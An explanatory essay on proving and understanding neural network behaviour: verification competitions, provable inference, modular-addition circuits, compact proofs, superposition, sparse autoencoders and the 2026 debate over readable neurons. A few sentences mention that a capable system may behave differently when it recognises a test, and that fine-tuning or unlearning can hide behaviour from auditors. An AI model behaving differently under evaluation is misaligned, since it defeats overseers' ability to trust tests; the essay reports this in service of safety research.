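The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to a chatbot application. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, a question that a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. The designers used a language model to convert each question and several paraphrases into lists of numbers, then drew the smallest box containing all of them. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. But the proof covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer, not the language model that produces its inputs. A new paraphrase could easily fall outside the box.

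Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) verified small transformers too. For some reviews, they proved that a transformer's label of positive or negative would stay the same if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. General-purpose language models are much larger. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16, and nobody appears to have proved a comparable property of a large chatbot's behaviour.

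"Provable inference" means proving which computation produced an output. FAR.AI, a research organisation, explains in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs and make them "attributable to a specific set of model weights". Customers could then check that the provider had run the model that outside evaluators tested, rather than a modified one. A dishonest answer from the right model would still have a valid signature.

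Even this narrower guarantee takes a lot of computation if it has to be a cryptographic proof that keeps the weights secret. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), the best such methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. The slowdown is shrinking, and researchers at FAR.AI's workshop thought real-time proofs for the largest models might be feasible within years.

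### Nobody can write down "honest"

A verifier needs a property to check, so faster verifiers would not be enough. For ACAS Xu, the engineers had precise physical quantities and a lookup table to compare with, and they still wrote one property that they later decided not to require. Image researchers have no formula for "this is a photograph of a cat". Local robustness avoids the need for one by requiring only that the network give nearby images the same label.

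The same method doesn't work well for text. Inserting the word "not" into a question is a tiny change, but it should often reverse the answer. A formal definition of honesty would have to relate a string of words to the facts, and probably also to what the model represents as true. Harmlessness depends on what the reader does with the text, so the same paragraph of chemistry can be harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's.

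Substitutes can be formalised. One could try to prove that a model never prints a particular password, but such a model could still spell the password backwards. Or one could train a second network to score how harmful a text is, and try to prove that the model's outputs always get a low score. The model could then still produce any harmful text that the second network mistakenly scores as low.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people should pursue proofs for AI systems anyway. Their approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They point out that tests can miss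 rare failures, and that a capable system may behave differently if it recognises a test. They also argue that AI should be held to the same standard as other dangerous industries, where engineers already have to give quantitative safety guarantees.

Under this proposal, a powerful AI could write a plan or a small control program for the verifier to check, so the proof wouldn't necessarily have to cover billions of weights. The AI could even supply the proof, since a short, trustworthy program can check it even if the AI isn't trusted. This handles the problem of size well but doesn't solve the problem of specification.

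Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that any such proof applies only to the world model. He argues that biology and human society are too complicated to model precisely enough, and that nobody could measure their current state accurately enough to apply the model. Supporters accept that a guarantee is only as good as the world model, and hope to allow for uncertainty by making the model cautious. But a model cautious enough to cover everything a persuasive chatbot might do to its users would probably rule out most conversations.

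The objection is weaker where engineers had a specification before they had a network. One group of networks in the competition predicts settings for an electricity grid. The checks come from physics, which requires the power flowing into and out of each point to balance, and from the equipment, which limits how much each line can carry. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 cases, and in 58 of those it proved that any violations stay within a set tolerance.

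### Proofs without an explanation

The two-case proof for the |x| network also shows why the network is right, but the proofs for the aircraft networks do not. Another of the ACAS Xu properties is that no network outputs "clear of conflict" when the aircraft is overtaking a slower intruder straight ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, with about 570 splits each. A reader who checked every case would be sure that the property holds, but would not know how the network detects the danger.

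Researchers can also build a proof from an understood mechanism, but they have to find the mechanism first, which can be computationally hard too.

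## A network trained on modular addition, read down to its algorithm

The best-understood trained network is probably one that adds two whole numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. After 112 the count returns to 0, so 60 + 70 gives 17 rather than 130. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out from its weights how it finds the answer.

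The network has one layer and about 227,000 weights. It receives the two numbers, a and b, as unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 60 comes after 59. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Attention combines the two lists, 512 ReLU neurons process the result, and a last set of weights scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network's output is the answer with the highest score.

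Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. It began to answer the other sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and then became almost perfect. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and theorists have also found it in much simpler models.

### The algorithm

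The network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency k, the number a goes to the point with coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which is ka/113 of a turn from the point for 0. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

When k = 14, the number 60 is 840/113 turns from the start, or 49/113 of a turn after dropping the seven whole turns. In the same way, 70 is at 76/113. The two angles add up to 125/113, or 12/113 without the whole turn. The number 17 is at the same angle, because 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12.

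The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to add the angles indirectly. Writing w for 2πk/113, the standard trigonometric identities are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For 60 and 70, the first gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. The attention heads and the neurons compute these products approximately. The last set of weights then compares the result with every candidate answer c, using

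cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so this step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies k, with each term multiplied by a positive coefficient. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1.

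The example also shows why one frequency would not be enough. With k = 14 alone, 17 scores 1 but 9 and 25 score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The other four waves do not all peak at 9 and 25. If all five waves count equally, 17 scores 5, while 9 and 25 score about 1.4. The next-highest scores after 17 are about 2.6, at 1 and 33.

### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activations repeat at regular intervals. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. The formula for the scores accounts for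 95 per cent of their variation across all sums and answers.

A stronger test is to change the network and see whether it fails as the explanation predicts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The neurons feed the scores through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues erased these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. So the explanation covers nearly everything in the network that helps it add, and most of what remains makes it slightly worse.

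Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study the delay, going back through the training run with two new measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies are left in the scores, and "excluded loss" is the loss on the training sums when those five are removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to the algorithm even for sums it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit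 efficiency* (2023) likewise attributes the delay to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause that was not visible in the test accuracy. But the two measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have used them as a warning during the original run. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the improvement would come.

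### Clocks and pizzas

The algorithm is not the only one that training can find. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They named Nanda and colleagues' procedure the "clock" and discovered another, the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint falls on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, and the lines for different sums divide the circle into slices. Each frequency then contributes

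|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score for c, where w is now 2πk/59. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

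Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. A network with normal attention used the clock algorithm and got every sum right with three circles.

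The difference probably arises because the clock needs to multiply inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU. As Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks switched fairly sharply from clock to pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Both kinds of network can be perfectly accurate, so testing their answers would not reveal which algorithm a network uses. Other algorithms are also possible. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

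There was also a gap in the explanation. Researchers knew what went into the ReLU neurons and what came out, but had checked the step between by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for pizza networks. Averaging leaves a point at half the required angle, so the neurons have to double it. Neuron i computes roughly ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)), where φᵢ is its own fixed offset, and passes the result to answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φᵢ). The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the integral

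∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on numerical integration.

Yip and colleagues used this to put an upper bound on the error for all inputs at once, without running the neurons on each of them. They proved that the sum differs from the integral by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The true difference, which they found by trying every input, was 3 to 5 per cent. The bound is loose because the proof assumes the worst case in every rectangle, whereas the real errors partly cancel.

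Yip and colleagues also corrected the pizza account. The complete scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, because most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza formula is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the doubled waves but thought they had little effect on the answers. In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires.

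### Why training finds sines and cosines

Reading the trained weights shows what the network computes but not why gradient descent produced those weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) offers an explanation based on the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. Training tends towards weights that make this gap large relative to the size of the weights, and in modular addition such weights consist of sines and cosines.

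Other work studies how the network changes during training. Kunin and colleagues applied their account of stepwise learning to modular addition and found that each step adds one frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives the waves and the delayed generalisation from the equations of gradient descent. It compares the choice of frequency to a lottery, in which small advantages in the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

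*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theorists who write the weights as sums of waves from the outset have already assumed that waves are the right description. The paper instead starts from statistics of the training data and derives which waves will dominate. Its derivations cover two-layer networks, which are simpler than the transformer Nanda and colleagues analyzed, so researchers are closer to explaining how networks can learn modular addition than how that particular transformer learned it.

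Reading a network's algorithm poses a similar difficulty, because one has to know which patterns to look for. Networks trained to multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a messier method, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been using the wrong transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2 modulo 113. When the inputs are ordered by exponent instead of by size, their embeddings again form a few clean waves, and the network multiplies by using the clock algorithm to add the exponents.

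Mathematicians understood both operations long before anyone trained a network on them. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, so a researcher reading a chatbot's weights would not know which transform to try. Kunin and colleagues cite studies that found similar waves in language models doing arithmetic, so the result has some relevance to larger models. But arithmetic is a small part of what those models do, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a single layer.

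### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running all 12,769 sums proves how accurate the modular addition network is. This method becomes impractical as inputs get longer, but understanding a network's mechanism might allow a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

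These networks have only attention and no ReLU neurons. Their attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, and they copy whatever they attend to. Running a network on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the networks.

A second proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than the first. It uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The proof shows that accuracy is at least 95.31 per cent on average.

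A third kind of proof uses the whole mechanism. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the least favourable one. It takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2 per cent. Gross and colleagues also used the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with one of the numbers. Without it, a proof of about the same length guaranteed 34.9 per cent.

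Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and usually gave weaker guarantees. At a given length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A proof is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because whatever the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee.

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a single simple pattern. Gross and colleagues could replace the final product with its main pattern and introduce little error. But when they replaced each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

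If 10,000 unrelated errors of 0.01 are as likely to be positive as negative, they typically add up to about 1. Without information about how the errors are related, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 100. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a particular network. If so, it would be harder to prove things about deeper networks, even if researchers understood their main mechanism perfectly.

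### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' work, is now pursuing estimates instead of proofs. An estimate can treat unexplained errors as random until someone finds a reason not to. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as by running it on random inputs. The method must be "mechanistic", which the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains roughly as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

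The average output of a single ReLU neuron is easy to calculate. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a deeper network, each neuron adds up many earlier activations, so its input is only approximately normal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that passes a description of these distributions from layer to layer. The description includes the averages, how the activations vary together, and optionally finer corrections for departures from the normal shape.

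They proved that for a network of fixed depth and sufficient width n, the best version of this method needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they ran most of their experiments with ReLU. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

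The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a network, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. Sampling would almost certainly not encounter such an event in that many runs. The main purpose of the research is to catch rare dangerous behaviour that tests miss.

All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder, because training creates specific patterns that a description based on nearly normal distributions misses. The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and they would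 consider matching sampling on one with 432 a major breakthrough.

It may be impossible to extract enough information from the finished weights to understand the network. *A Mike's-Eye View* points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it, and someone could in principle scramble a network's weights the same way. The center therefore plans to follow training and record each piece of structure as it forms, though it doesn't yet have a nontrivial example of such structure that it fully understands.

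In 2026, the center and the company AIcrowd started a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, which now have 32 layers. AIcrowd tells contestants that "a neural network isn't a black box, we have its weights". Paul Christiano, who returned that year to lead the center, calls OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" in *returning to arc*. They can both be right, because AIcrowd is talking about access to the weights, while Christiano is talking about understanding how the network works. Christiano thinks it very likely that GPT-5.6 has an explanation in principle, but less likely than not that finding such explanations is about as easy as training the models. He gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

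## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over readable neurons

Nanda and colleagues could read the modular addition network partly because most of its neurons each followed a single wave. In networks trained on photographs or text, many neurons seemed to make no sense. The most famous of them, in Google's 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI reported this in *Zoom In* (2020).

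The researchers collected the photographs that most activated the cat-and-car neuron, and also adjusted artificial images until its response was as strong as possible. The artificial images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Its activation doesn't show which of them is in the picture, so a large weight from this neuron to another is hard to interpret.

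### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* also proposed an explanation, which became known as superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which can work if the features rarely occur together.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which can be positive or negative, and has to represent cats, cars and violins. It could use

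cat = (0.5, 0.87), car = (0.5, −0.87), violin = (−1, 0),

which are three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. To find the overlap between two directions, one multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For cat and violin this gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5, and the other two pairs have the same overlap.

A later neuron can detect cats by computing the overlap between the activations and the cat direction, then applying ReLU. If the picture contains only a cat, the overlap is 1. If it contains only a car or only a violin, the overlap is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Two numbers are therefore enough to represent three things, as long as they appear one at a time. A picture with both a cat and a car gives (1, 0), which has an overlap of only 0.5 with each of their directions. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every overlap is 0. But if each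 appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, then among pictures with at least one of them, only about 1 per cent have more than one.

The first activation is 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car. Anyone who looked only at this activation would see a cat-and-car neuron, and would search for something that cats and cars have in common without finding it.

Larger layers have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a small network to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network packed them into overlapping directions. This shows that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition caused the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1.

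### Sparse autoencoders

Two measurements in 2023 suggested that neurons in language models were even harder to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic asked a person to rate the interpretability of neurons from a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in a GPT-2 model and then predict its activations from the description. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

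Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* made the familiar point that knowing a network's arithmetic does not explain its behaviour. To address this, Anthropic stopped interpreting individual neurons and looked for the directions in which the network had stored its features.

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions. Given the activations x, it computes

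f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d·f + b_d,

where f has many more entries than x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises reproduction errors, and the second penalises using many dictionary items at once. In the example with three arrows, a three-item dictionary could turn (0.5, 0.87) back into "cat". It would slightly understate the cat's strength, because the best value of f for a single active item of length 1 is 1 − λ/2 rather than 1.

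Bricken and colleagues' dictionary items had a median score of 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised that feature's activation, the model generated text saying it was the bridge.

But a dictionary only approximates the network. OpenAI trained one with 16 million items on GPT-4's activations. When the researchers ran GPT-4 using the dictionary's reproduction of those activations, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. A dictionary also has no obviously correct size, since a larger one often splits a feature into several narrower ones.

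In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using dictionary items to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages that were not in its training data. Classifiers based on a few dictionary items did clearly worse on those new kinds. By December the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful work, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

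The need for a dictionary also became less clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They then used neurons to locate the circuits behind particular behaviours.

### Cammarata changes his mind

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped discover the cat-and-car neuron, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread it. The essay drew attention well beyond the field. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the claim. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

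Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape found in both cat faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This contradicts the conclusion in *Zoom In*. One could test the V-shape explanation by showing the network a V without a cat or car. Without such tests, a shared property is weak evidence that the neuron responds to it, because almost any two objects have some shape or texture in common.

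Cammarata also rejects the circuit that first suggested superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer, as if the network were storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata's main evidence from vision is a set of retrained networks. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made architectural changes that have since become common, without changing the network's size or training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He blames the earlier result on architectural problems in the deep layers, made worse by weak tools for examining them.

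Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should combine unrelated things most often. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is better evidence than the V shape because the two explanations imply different results. However, it comes from image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed list of categories.

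Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an explanation for the remaining mixtures. In this process, a neuron learns to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't seen how each step led to the next might think the finished neuron combined unrelated things.

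### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata's most quoted number comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He counted "poles" rather than neurons. In a model like this, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs,

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the list of incoming numbers, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can have a strong positive activation on some inputs and a strong negative one on others. Each sign is a pole.

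He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. A neuron can therefore have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, even when each pole has only one main job. If the poles were independent, both would have a single main job in about 81 per cent of neurons.

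The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. If such responses count, each neuron responds to more things, though they are related. The auditor must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one concept or two. When Cammarata looked only at strong activations, in small samples, about 97 per cent of neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures. He treats all these figures as rough and thinks the exact score matters little.

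The tools can also make a neuron look less readable than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have an unrelated function, but it was detecting when "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Some of the rise since 2023 therefore reflects better tools and a different way of counting, as well as newer models.

### Removing neurons and predicting them

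The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few "experts", or groups of neurons, and the other experts are inactive for that token.

In the first test, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero every time the model ran. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which is small considering how much they removed, but not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2, that rise would be 0.058, slightly more than the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

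In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Following what the largest model does on one token therefore means considering about twenty times as many active neurons as in the smallest.

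inneratom-ai also noticed that Goodfire's test had left one expert untouched, the "shared" expert that works on every token. With its neurons included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of active neurons instead of 7.8. A better way of choosing them brings this down to 12 per cent, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". Both words end in "ado", which may be why the neuron responds to both or may be a coincidence. Whether someone considers the neuron polysemantic could depend on which explanation is right.

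They then let AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A judge model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test because random text is usually about something else. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of passage. Given 1,000 passages, the judge would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the right one, but would also wrongly flag about 50 others.

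A harder test was to predict a neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

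A capable agent might find a theme in almost any set of texts, so good descriptions alone do not show that neurons are special. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of neurons in image networks looked as meaningful as single neurons. Partly for this reason, Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines. If the model uses neurons as its units, neurons should have clearer functions than random directions through the same activations.

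### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what it contributes. They did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Shone and Dunlap use the fact that a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, w, multiplied by its activation, so its contributions can differ only in size and sign.

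One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Someone who looked only at the inputs would miss this shared effect and call the neuron polysemantic. An automated description based on when it fires does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons respond to only one kind of input, since the John neuron responds to more than one and still counts as clean. The finding also doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept with their positive pole and another with their negative pole, because the two never occur together.

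Shone and Dunlap also tested two other objections to reading neurons. The first was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, as earlier work had suggested, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

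Shone and Dunlap's second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examines whether neurons are useful for safety. In open-weight models, neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, for much the same reason. Someone who already knows what to look for and has examples can train a classifier on them directly.

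Neurons should be more useful when nobody has examples of the behaviour they are looking for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Testing only the models' answers could easily have missed this.

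Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering behaviour, so they now seem to be a serious alternative to learned dictionaries for several practical purposes, whether or not superposition explains the cat-and-car neuron.

### Interference between features

Even if every neuron had one clear job, researchers would still have to work out how the jobs fit together. The residual stream has far fewer entries than a model has things to communicate, so some of its directions overlap. In the example with three arrows, if one part of a network writes "cat" and another reads "car", the connection between them has a strength of −0.5. The network may have no use for this connection, which exists only because the three arrows have to share a plane.

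Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They regard these weights as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. Anthropic's researchers began tracing single answers mainly to avoid them.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found interference weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a 256-entry residual stream through which it must handle 4,096 different tokens. To read it, the researchers replaced its neurons with 4,096 learned features and calculated every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights", more than 100 times as many as the original model had.

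The network can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But on the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which would produce "INutions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The network still gets the word right because its other paths all give "E" a fairly high score and together outweigh the direct path's push toward "utions".

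A large weight can thus be useless, and Turner and colleagues needed a better measure of importance. They defined a weight's effectiveness as roughly

½·E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, the variance uses the model's own probabilities p for those tokens, and E averages over the training text. A weight that adds 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000125. One that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 8,000 times as much. They also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when one removes the weight. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful.

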